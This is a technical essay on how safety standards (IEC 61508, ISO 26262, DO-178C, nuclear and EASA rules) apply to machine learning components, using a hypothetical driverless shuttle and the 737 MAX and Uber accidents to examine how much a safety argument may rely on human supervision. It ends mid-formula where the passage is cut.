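# Demonstrating the safety of machine learning components before deployment and without human intervention

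## What safety standards require before a system enters service

Safety standards for aircraft, cars, trains, nuclear plants and industrial machinery all require whoever builds a safety-related system to produce evidence that it works before anyone depends on it. The standards also limit how far that evidence may rely on a person noticing a failure and stepping in. Engineers developed these rules for hardware, which wears out, and later for software, which programmers write from requirements. Training sets the behaviour of a machine learning (ML) component by fitting a model to example data, and nobody writes down the rules that the component follows. Regulators, standards committees and researchers have not yet settled what evidence would be good enough for such a component.

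Safety engineers in all these industries define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so engineers count a system as safe once its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, stresses how much this level depends on context, noting that the Wright brothers accepted more risk in flying than people accept today.

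A safety function is one that must work, or must not fail dangerously, to keep a risk acceptably low. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that could burst. Hazard analysis determines what the function must do, which in this case is to open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Risk assessment determines how dependably the function must do this, here well enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers call this dependability safety integrity.

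A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers along public streets. A neural network detects pedestrians in the shuttle's camera images, and conventional software brakes when a detected pedestrian is in the way. Detecting pedestrians is therefore a safety function, and the network is the ML component that performs it. The requirement "report every pedestrian" is harder to make precise than "open at 2.6 bar" because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

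### The standards and their levels

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions in any industry. It was designed as a basis for other standards, and committees have since written versions for process plants, machinery and nuclear power. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Aviation developed its own set of standards. All but one of these standards grade their requirements by integrity level, so the developer must do and document more work when a failure would have worse consequences.

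| Standard | Scope | Integrity levels | Who judges compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest | Assessors independent of the developers, often from a certification body |
| ISO 26262 | Cars and other road vehicles: hazards from malfunctions | Automotive SIL (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest | The manufacturer, through assessors independent of the project; public authorities where vehicle law requires approval |
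| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles: hazards that arise without a malfunction | None of its own | As for ISO 26262 |
| ARP4754B | Development of aircraft and their systems | Development assurance level (DAL) A to E, with A the strictest | The aviation authority, such as the FAA in the US or EASA in Europe |
| DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) | Airborne software | Software level A to E, which follows from the DAL | The aviation authority |
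| EN 50126 and EN 50129 | Railways: the overall safety process, and electronic signalling systems | SIL 1 to 4 | An independent safety assessor, then the national safety authority |
| EN 50716 (successor to EN 50128) | Railway software | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | As for the other rail standards |

The levels do not convert into one another because engineers determine them differently under each standard. Under IEC 61508, they estimate the risk without the safety function, account for the risk reduction other measures already provide, and set the SIL according to the further reduction needed to reach a tolerable risk. Under ISO 26262, they rate the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle encounters the situation, and controllability, which is the chance that a driver or another person can avert the harm. In aviation, the level depends on the severity of a failure's effects, from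 A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety.

ISO 21448 is the exception without levels, and it matters for ML because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A pedestrian detector that overlooks a person in heavy rain may be running as built, on working hardware, and a standard about malfunctions does little to address that case. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) credited the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 with highlighting that an algorithm can work as trained but not as intended. They also found that the forerunner lacked strict criteria for the typical weaknesses of ML, such as poor handling of inputs unlike anything in the training data.

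Independent certification bodies, not the IEC, certify conformity to IEC standards, according to the foreword to the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). In aviation, a public authority decides whether an applicant has complied. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise DO-178C as a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that an applicant has met a rule. An applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level, according to the FAA and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

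### The numerical targets

IEC 61508 sets a range of failure rates for each safety integrity level (SIL). The measure used depends on how often the safety function has to act. An emergency shutdown valve may be needed only once in several years, so engineers quote the probability that it will fail when needed. For a function that acts more than once a year, or continuously, they quote the number of dangerous failures per hour.

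| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) | Probability of failure on demand (rare demand) | Risk reduction factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

If a plant without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years and needs only SIL 1. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Concepts and Requirements* that critical railway signalling functions often carry a SIL 4 requirement. SIL 4 is the highest level that anyone may claim for a single safety-related system. The IEC set its lower limits at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵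 on demand because it judged in 2010 that relatively complex systems could achieve no better.

Aviation has the best-known limit, fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, allows major failure conditions at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, hazardous ones at 10⁻⁷ and catastrophic ones at 10⁻⁹. Hazardous conditions include those that kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the crew. Catastrophic ones kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

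The 10⁻⁹ has a humbler origin than its reputation suggests. In the 1960s the British regulators who dealt with Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total turned out to be impractical. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

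10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. An applicant who meets it must still satisfy an older rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure appears. Under this rule, the FAA treats several failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A calculation that reaches 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

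The shuttle needs a target too. Its figures are assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- Ten times an hour the shuttle has an encounter, a situation in which the network must report a pedestrian for the shuttle to stop in time.
- The risk assessment leaves a budget of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses an hour. A dangerous miss is an encounter in which the report fails to come, or comes too late.

Dividing the budget by the encounters gives 10⁻⁸ per encounter, one dangerous miss in a hundred million. No operator or regulator supplied these inputs, but the budget is in a realistic region: it equals the FAA's figure for hazardous failure conditions and sits on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A thousand shuttles running ten hours a day would log 3.65 million hours a year and use up the allowance of one miss in a little under three years. (The 10⁻⁸ does not belong in the column for rare demands, since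 the network faces a demand every six minutes.)

Published examples for ML tend to set less strict requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) works through a notional hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft whose network detects the runway. It classes a missed runway as a major failure and allows it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. It can allow this much because the network is a small part of a larger system, does not control the aircraft directly, and has conventional subsystems that bound and monitor its output. The shuttle's network has no such safeguards so far, and its allowed failure probability per encounter is ten thousand times lower.

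### Random and systematic faults

A failure rate is a sensible measure for a relay or a pump because parts wear out at unpredictable moments but at a steady average rate, which a manufacturer can measure by testing a few thousand of them. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, contrasts these random hardware failures with systematic faults, which stem from errors in specification and design. A systematic fault recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. For example, if a programmer forgot the leap year, every copy of the program fails on the same day.

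If two redundant relays fail independently, each once in ten thousand demands, both will fail together about once in a hundred million. Running a second copy of a program gives no protection against mistakes in the program, because both copies contain them. When one mistake makes both copies fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures are why the numbers for hardware cannot simply be applied to software.

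Systematic faults also cause a large share of failures in practice. The British Health and Safety Executive studied the primary causes of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. According to the IEC's account of that study, 44 per cent of the causes arose in specification, 15 per cent in design and implementation, and 6 per cent in installation and commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures therefore originated before the system entered service, although the sample is small and the percentages are only approximate. Testing that counts worn-out relays would have caught hardly any of the specification errors.

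The required rates of dangerous failure are too low to measure by running the software and counting failures, since 10⁹ hours is about 114,000 years. Nor can anyone compute the rates from the design. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the verification tool supplier Rapita Systems, states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

Where a failure rate cannot be measured, the standards accept evidence of how a system was developed. The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It still allows developers to claim the target failure measure for a safety function if they have met all the requirements of the standard, and it bases the requirements against systematic faults on industrial experience and judgement. A SIL 3 claim for software therefore describes how developers built it, not an observed rate of less than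 one failure in ten million hours. In aviation, the FAA takes the same approach to complex systems. It still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple ones, but where a system has too many states for that, applicants may use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The required rigour rises with the severity of a possible failure.

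The accident record is evidence that the substitution works. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because results in service have been acceptable. But these results reflect the whole aviation safety system, which *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes as a stack of imperfect layers in which redundancy, maintenance and training back up the engineering. The record cannot isolate what rigorous software development contributes, let alone show that level A software fails a hundred times less often than level B. It does support the conclusion that this kind of rigour, applied to this kind of software and surrounded by those other layers, has been good enough.

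### Rigour in practice: DO-178C

The process evidence for DO-178C consists mainly of linked documents, and people can check each link. The outline in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) runs from planning through requirements, design, coding and integration to verification, and ends with ten tables of objectives, graded by software level. A chapter on additional considerations briefly covers statistical models of software reliability.

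The system's designers first allocate requirements to the software. Developers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. At each step, reviewers compare the new document with the one it was derived from and check that it is accurate, consistent, verifiable and complete. They review the source code in the same way.

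Under the traceability rule, as Durand and colleagues summarise it, each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the results of those tests. The links can be followed in both directions, which reveals missing functions, where no code implements a requirement, and extraneous code, which the aircraft could execute although no requirement calls for it.

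Testers then write test cases from the requirements, not from the code, using inputs both inside and outside the normal range. After running the tests, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised and which parts they missed. This measurement serves more to find gaps and unneeded code than to score the quality of the tests, though people often treat it as a score. If tests for every requirement leave some code unexercised, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

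The level determines how detailed the audit must be. Suppose the shuttle's conventional braking software followed the same rules and contained this decision: if (pedestrian in path and shuttle moving) or door open, then brake. Level C requires statement coverage, and a single test in which the shuttle brakes will execute the brake command. Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must make the whole condition true at least once and false at least once. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage. For each of the three parts, a pair of tests must show that changing that part alone changes the outcome. Four tests can do this here, compared with eight for all combinations. A decision with twenty parts may need as few as 21 tests instead of more than a million, which is why engineers settled on this criterion as a practical substitute for testing every combination.

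The number of objectives also rises with the level, from none at level E to 26 at D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but much of its added cost comes from the finer coverage and from the objectives that someone other than the author must verify, which rise from 18 to 30. Throughout, configuration management lets the team show that the program on the aircraft is the one it reviewed and tested.

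Meeting these requirements means that people can say why each line of code exists, what it should do, who checked it and which test ran it, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The claim that such software rarely fails dangerously rests on the idea that a serious error would have had to get past several reviews and tests by people who knew what the code was for.

### A component that nobody programmed

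Engineers build the shuttle's detector differently. They choose a network architecture with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect street images in which people have drawn a box round every pedestrian. A training algorithm runs the images through the network, compares the output with the boxes, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The engineers tune the training settings on a second set of images and keep a third set to estimate generalisation, which is how well the network performs on inputs it was not trained on. Tambon and colleagues describe conventional programming as deductive, because programmers write the rules, and training as inductive, because it generates the rules from data. The practices of DO-178C still apply to the code that executes the network, but this code is largely multiplication and addition, and one photograph of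 an empty street can exercise most of it. Full structural coverage would therefore be almost no evidence that the network can find a child in a dark coat. That depends on the parameters, which nobody can trace to requirements one by one. The closest thing to a specification is the data, and the National Academies committee notes that this is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. A team could therefore meet every DO-178C objective for the code and still have no grounds for claiming 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses an hour. For conventional software, that claim relied on people reading the rules and judging them right, which they cannot do for a network that has no written rules.

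## How much a safety argument may rely on a person

One way to compensate for the missing evidence is to have a person supervise the component. If nobody can show that the shuttle's network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred million encounters, an attendant with a brake pedal might provide the remaining risk reduction. Nuclear, process, automotive and aviation standards all allow engineers to take some credit for human action, meaning that part of the risk reduction they claim comes from a person who notices a failure and corrects it. The standards limit this credit and attach conditions to it, and the limits differ a great deal between industries.

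### Nuclear plants and the first thirty minutes

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses nuclear sites against its Safety Assessment Principles. Under Principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically when a fast-acting fault occurs, typically one that develops in less than 30 minutes, and "no human intervention should then be necessary to deliver the safety function ...". Under Principle ESS.9, if people have to help at some point, the site's licensee should demonstrate that the safety system can work unaided for long enough. A supporting paragraph gives this time as about 30 minutes, in line with international practice for power reactors.

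Under ESS.8, people can add to the protection at any time, but their intervention must not be "necessary", so the safety case has to hold up without it. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, allows control room staff to start a safety system by hand before the automation does, or to step in during the 30 minutes if the system has failed to work. They must not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is responding correctly to a live demand.

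The 30-minute figure is a convention. ONR says it isn't based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need, because the true figure would depend on the event and the plant. The rule is based on the premise that people make most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, faced with many alarms, and don't yet understand the situation. It pushes designers to build protection with enough capacity to cover the first 30 minutes, for example enough cooling water that nobody has to top it up during that time.

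ONR counts the time from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The association of Western European nuclear regulators counts it from when the fault begins, which requires slightly less of the plant if detection takes time.

Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to detect and diagnose a fault and plan a response, then 8 minutes to carry it out. The crew could finish after 20 minutes, but under the rule the safety case may only count on them starting at minute 30 and finishing at minute 38. The licensee must show that the plant stays safe until then. The 18 minutes between the crew being ready and the credited start are a margin for errors in the estimate. If detection, diagnosis and planning took 40 minutes, the credited action would start at minute 40 and end at minute 48. For a job outside the control room, analysts allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis,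 then add time for communication, travel and the work itself.

This rule applies to design basis analysis, the deliberately pessimistic study of faults that the plant must withstand. In a probabilistic safety analysis, engineers use their best estimate of how quickly people act and need not assume 30 minutes. If an existing plant can't comply, the licensee may make an individual case for it, but must show that automation is not reasonably practicable.

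ONR also accepts that the convention can be too cautious, and gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is in control of the load, only a few obvious things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. A safety case might credit such a driver with reacting to an alarm in much less than half an hour. Stopping is also the right response to an undetected pedestrian, but the shuttle's attendant does not meet all of ONR's conditions. These include direct involvement in the task and a clear, unambiguous signal that a fault has begun. The attendant is not driving, and the network gives no signal when it misses a pedestrian.

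In 2026 ONR consulted on a revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The draft covers people who supervise automation more fully. Designers would have to consider whether someone must monitor an automated function and take over after a failure, and allow for the time and information that person needs to understand the situation. Any human action that is important to reducing risk would become a "human based safety claim", which the licensee would have to define, classify and support with evidence. Analysts would also have to avoid multiplying human error probabilities together until the result is unrealistically low, since two people who watch the same screen, for example, are not independent safeguards.

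None of this was written for machine learning. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study commissioned by the regulator ONR, concluded that the existing principles are strong but the supporting guidance needs interpretation before anyone can apply it meaningfully to ML.

### An operator who answers an alarm

IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, allows a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for an operator who answers an alarm from the plant's ordinary control system. This means analysts must assume that the response fails at least one time in ten. If a hazard requires a factor of 1,000, the operator may provide a factor of 10 and automatic protection must provide the remaining factor of 100. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. If a tank overfills because its level sensor sticks, an alarm that relies on the same sensor does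 not count.

A factor of 10 would raise the allowance for the shuttle's network from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per encounter, which is still only one in ten million. The attendant could justify that factor only if something other than the network raised the alarm. A second sensor could do that, but equipment that can detect the missed pedestrian in time to warn a person can also apply the brakes directly, and will do so sooner than the person would.

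### Drivers and controllability

ISO 26262 gives credit for human action in the risk rating, where engineers combine a controllability class (C) with severity (S) and exposure (E). In class C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other people involved could usually avoid the harm. In class C2 at least 90 per cent could, and in class C3 fewer than 90 per cent could.

For the shuttle, severity is S3, since hitting a pedestrian can kill. Exposure is E4, the highest class, because the shuttle encounters pedestrians on practically every trip. Only controllability is left to settle:

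| Who could avert the collision | Controllability | ASIL with S3 and E4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attentive driver with ample time to brake | C1 | B |
| An attentive driver with little time to spare | C2 | C |
| No driver | C3 | D |

The network is the same in all three rows. Removing the driver raises the required integrity by two levels because the equipment now has to do what the driver did.

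Class C1 implies that the human response fails at most once in a hundred times. That is ten times the credit a process plant may take for an operator responding to an alarm, although the driver may have only a second or two to respond. The likely reason, which ONR also gives for the crane, is that a driver is already steering and watching the road, while a control room operator may be busy with something else. ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is licensed, fit to drive and taking the care that traffic law demands. All of this describes someone who is driving, so a safety argument can't simply take the same credit for a person who watches software drive.

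ISO 26262 also takes into account what other people can do to avoid harm, and a pedestrian may jump out of the way. To justify a C2 rating on that basis, the manufacturer would have to show that at least nine in ten pedestrians would get clear of a shuttle that does not brake. That claim is hard to defend because some pedestrians are small children or are looking at their phones, so C3 is the sensible choice.

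### Pilots

Aviation engineers factor in pilots' responses when they classify failures. In the FAA's guidance on system design, the severity of a failure condition depends partly on its effect on the crew. A major condition significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous one may cause so much distress or work that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. Applicants may assume that the crew will respond correctly if they have time, the response needs no exceptional skill or strength, and it does not interfere with other safety tasks.

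Analysts do not assign the pilots a failure rate, because the FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. The credit is all or nothing. If the analysts decide that pilots would recover from a failure that would otherwise destroy the aircraft, they may classify the failure as major instead of catastrophic. Its allowed probability then rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. This is a risk reduction factor of 10,000, compared with 10 for the process operator and 100 for the driver in class C1, although the FAA does not describe the credit as a risk reduction factor. A jet crew is highly trained and already at the controls, but the whole factor still depends on a judgement about how people will behave in a situation they may never have met.

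### Two cases in which the credit failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no machine learning. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. On both flights a single faulty sensor activated it repeatedly.

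The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had classified the hazard of an uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the controls and the trim, and follow a procedure they already knew. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but simulated only the movement and not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess such assumptions, taking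 all the alerts into account.

This is a common-cause failure in which one of the two channels was a person, because the fault that made a rescue necessary also made it harder. The credit given to the pilots also affected the design by avoiding a catastrophic classification. That classification would have required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, and a function that relied on one sensor probably could not have met that requirement.

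A third crew had the same problem on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate from, but only one of the three crews coped, and the assessment was based on the assumption that practically every crew would cope.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With each new classification it discarded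 the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the vehicle's path.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay its response by one second, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the driver to deal with emergencies. The driver was looking at a phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of its drivers, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who watch a system that rarely fails. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

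The 737 crews were paying attention but could not make sense of what they saw, whereas the Tempe accident happened in a simple situation that nobody was watching. We cannot infer from either accident how often human rescue works, because a successful rescue seldom leads to an investigation. But the complacency problem gets worse as the component gets better. If the shuttle met its target, an attendant would see one dangerous miss in ten million hours, or roughly one in 5,000 working years. Even with a network ten thousand times worse, a miss would come about once in 1,000 hours, or twice a working year, and hardly anyone stays ready to brake within a second for something that rare.

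### EASA's levels of authority

EASA ranks AI systems on a scale of how much authority people give them. Level 0 covers systems that only process information in the background. Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper, from March 2024, contains guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and outlines Level 3.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the system |
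| 1A | Improves what the person can perceive | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A | Carries out actions that help the person reach their own goal | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal, also carrying out actions | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
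| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Monitors from a distance as a safeguard |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

With an attendant who oversees every manoeuvre and can override it, the shuttle would be at Level 2. With a remote operator it would be at 3A, and with nobody at 3B. (EASA regulates aircraft, so the comparison is only an analogy.)

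The AI level describes authority. EASA assesses how dangerous a failure would be separately, through the development assurance level, and having a human supervisor does not lower the assurance level required. In Issue 02, EASA said that it would initially accept no supervised-learning components containing items at assurance level A or B, the two strictest. This restriction applies at both AI Level 1 and Level 2. EASA also does not allow the assurance level to be reduced for items inside an ML component for now.

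EASA has also become more explicit about token supervision. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask each applicant whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The roles that Boeing assumed for its pilots and Uber for its safety driver would not have met that standard.

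### Oversight when nobody is present

In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 applications. EASA (2026) described these applications as opening the way to operations in which the human end user is present only remotely or not at all. The paper is not binding, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. It matters here mainly because a major safety regulator is working out what should replace the supervising human.

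*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of the 239-page paper, describes two arrangements. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system sends an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a human supervisor. This account is second-hand, so its finer points may not match the paper.

Remote oversight suits problems that the system can recognise and that leave a person time to respond. If a camera fails or a lorry blocks the street, the shuttle can stop and call an operator. Remote oversight does not protect a pedestrian whom the network has missed, because the operator receives no alert. Even an instant alert would leave the operator very little time. At 20 kilometres an hour the shuttle covers more than five metres a second, and a person who has been looking at something else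 needs several seconds to take in the scene.

Delegated oversight has no such delay, but the overseer is a machine, so it is not human oversight in any ordinary sense. Any risk reduction the machine provides is engineered, so its developers would need to specify it, give it an integrity level and produce evidence that it works. They would also have to show that it does not fail together with the component it monitors. A second network trained on the same street images, for example, could easily miss the same child in a dark coat. A safety argument should give such a system only the credit its evidence supports, whether or not it is called oversight.

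According to the blog post, EASA designed both arrangements to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that high-risk AI systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

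A natural person is a human being, so delegated oversight fits this wording poorly. It might comply if people supervised the fleet through the oversight system and kept the power to halt it, but a machine that only imitates a watchful person does not meet the text as it stands. EASA has more flexibility because Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead requires new aviation rules to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA published a first proposal for such rules in November 2025, and it told the trade publisher Halldale that a second will connect them to existing aviation law. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, by September 2026, EASA was moving towards requirements for each aviation domain. The Act also applies indirectly to road vehicles, so a shuttle in the EU would meet the substance of Article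 14 through vehicle approval rules.

Where the Act's high-risk duties do apply directly, they now start later than planned. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing on draft European Commission guidelines, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by area, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The National Law Review reported that the law delaying them entered into force in July 2026.

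The same draft guidelines help to reconcile the AI Act, which requires human intervention, with safety standards that discourage relying on it. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and oversight is a duty that comes with the classification. A manufacturer can therefore give people the means to intervene, as Article 14 requires, and still leave their intervention out of the risk calculation. Designers need to be careful about what an override can do. A button that stops the shuttle satisfies both Article 14 and ONR's idea that people may add protection but not remove it. If a button could release the brakes while the shuttle was stopping for a pedestrian, people would have more control but could cancel a correct safety action.

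The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants much stricter limits. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and cautions against rules that could grant AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is critical. Taken literally, this excludes Level 3 systems and the Level 2 systems that decide and act automatically under supervision. The ECA argues that people can anticipate how a situation will develop, while an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain (the conditions under which it is meant to work) may stop giving answers or give made-up ones without warning the user.

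The ECA represents pilots, whose jobs are at stake, but that does not make its argument wrong. The 737 MAX accidents support it in part, since software that could move the tail overpowered two crews. But they also show that pilots who are formally in command may be unable to take control in time. Keeping the decision with a human protects people only if the human can decide well in the seconds available, and the ECA's principle does not specify when that is the case.

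For large aircraft the dispute is not urgent. When EASA published its first concept paper, Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that EASA's roadmap projected fully autonomous airliners by 2035. More recently, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and Level 3B systems in 2050. This is a training manager's account, but it suggests that expectations have moved back by about fifteen years.

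### What "without human intervention" means

The phrase "without human intervention" must still allow for some human involvement. Guillaume Soudain, a senior software expert at EASA, told Aviation Week that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level, including 3B. People choose the training data, set the operational design domain, inspect the cameras and decide when to withdraw a fleet. The phrase also allows people to act when something goes wrong, since even ONR's operators may do so.

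A safety function can be defined as working without human intervention if the argument for it still meets its target on the assumption that nobody acts to correct a failure of the function. The assumption covers the time from the failure until harm occurs or the system reaches a safe state. The argument does not count any help that people do give during that time.

The time a person has to intervene depends on the hazard. In a nuclear plant it may be hours, and the safety case may rely on the operators after about the first half hour. For the shuttle it is a few seconds from when the network should have reported the pedestrian. Once the shuttle has stopped in a safe place, a remote operator has plenty of time, so the argument may reasonably rely on that person to decide when it moves again.

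The shuttle's safety argument may not rely on anyone to prevent a collision, including the passengers, a remote operator, an attendant if there is one, and the pedestrian, who might not jump clear. A machine that replaces a human overseer counts as equipment and needs its own evidence. The argument therefore starts from controllability class C3 and ASIL D, and the equipment alone has to keep dangerous misses down to one in a hundred million encounters.

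## Writing requirements for a function that cannot be fully specified

The shuttle's network is allowed at most one dangerous miss in a hundred million encounters, but this limit doesn't define a miss. To recognise one, engineers need a requirement that specifies the correct output for every input, which "report every pedestrian" doesn't do.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to define a pedestrian by rules. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a sign. Another rule is that an object taller than 8 feet (2.4 metres) is probably not a pedestrian, but this doesn't exclude most postboxes. Together, the two kinds of rule leave many objects unclassified,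 and Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that human categories need examples as well as rules. The rules also rely on words such as "leg" and "head", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

A training set supplies examples, but it doesn't replace the specification. A requirement to open a valve at 2.6 bar covers every pressure, including those nobody has tried, whereas a million labelled images give the correct output only for those images. The network's success on them proves little, because the training algorithm adjusted the parameters until the network got them right. The training set may also contain too few of the rare situations in which people get hurt, and the streets may change after the photographs are taken. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a network that finds runways.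 No text or model can list every way a runway may look, so developers collect millions of images and hope that the data will complete the requirements.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software and lists 83 methods for developing it. Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of the verification and testing methods would remain usable if engineers had no specification, or could not interpret the implementation. Verification here means checking each design step against the one before it, for example by inspecting code. Testing means running the software. For each ASIL, a, they calculated a score:

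S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

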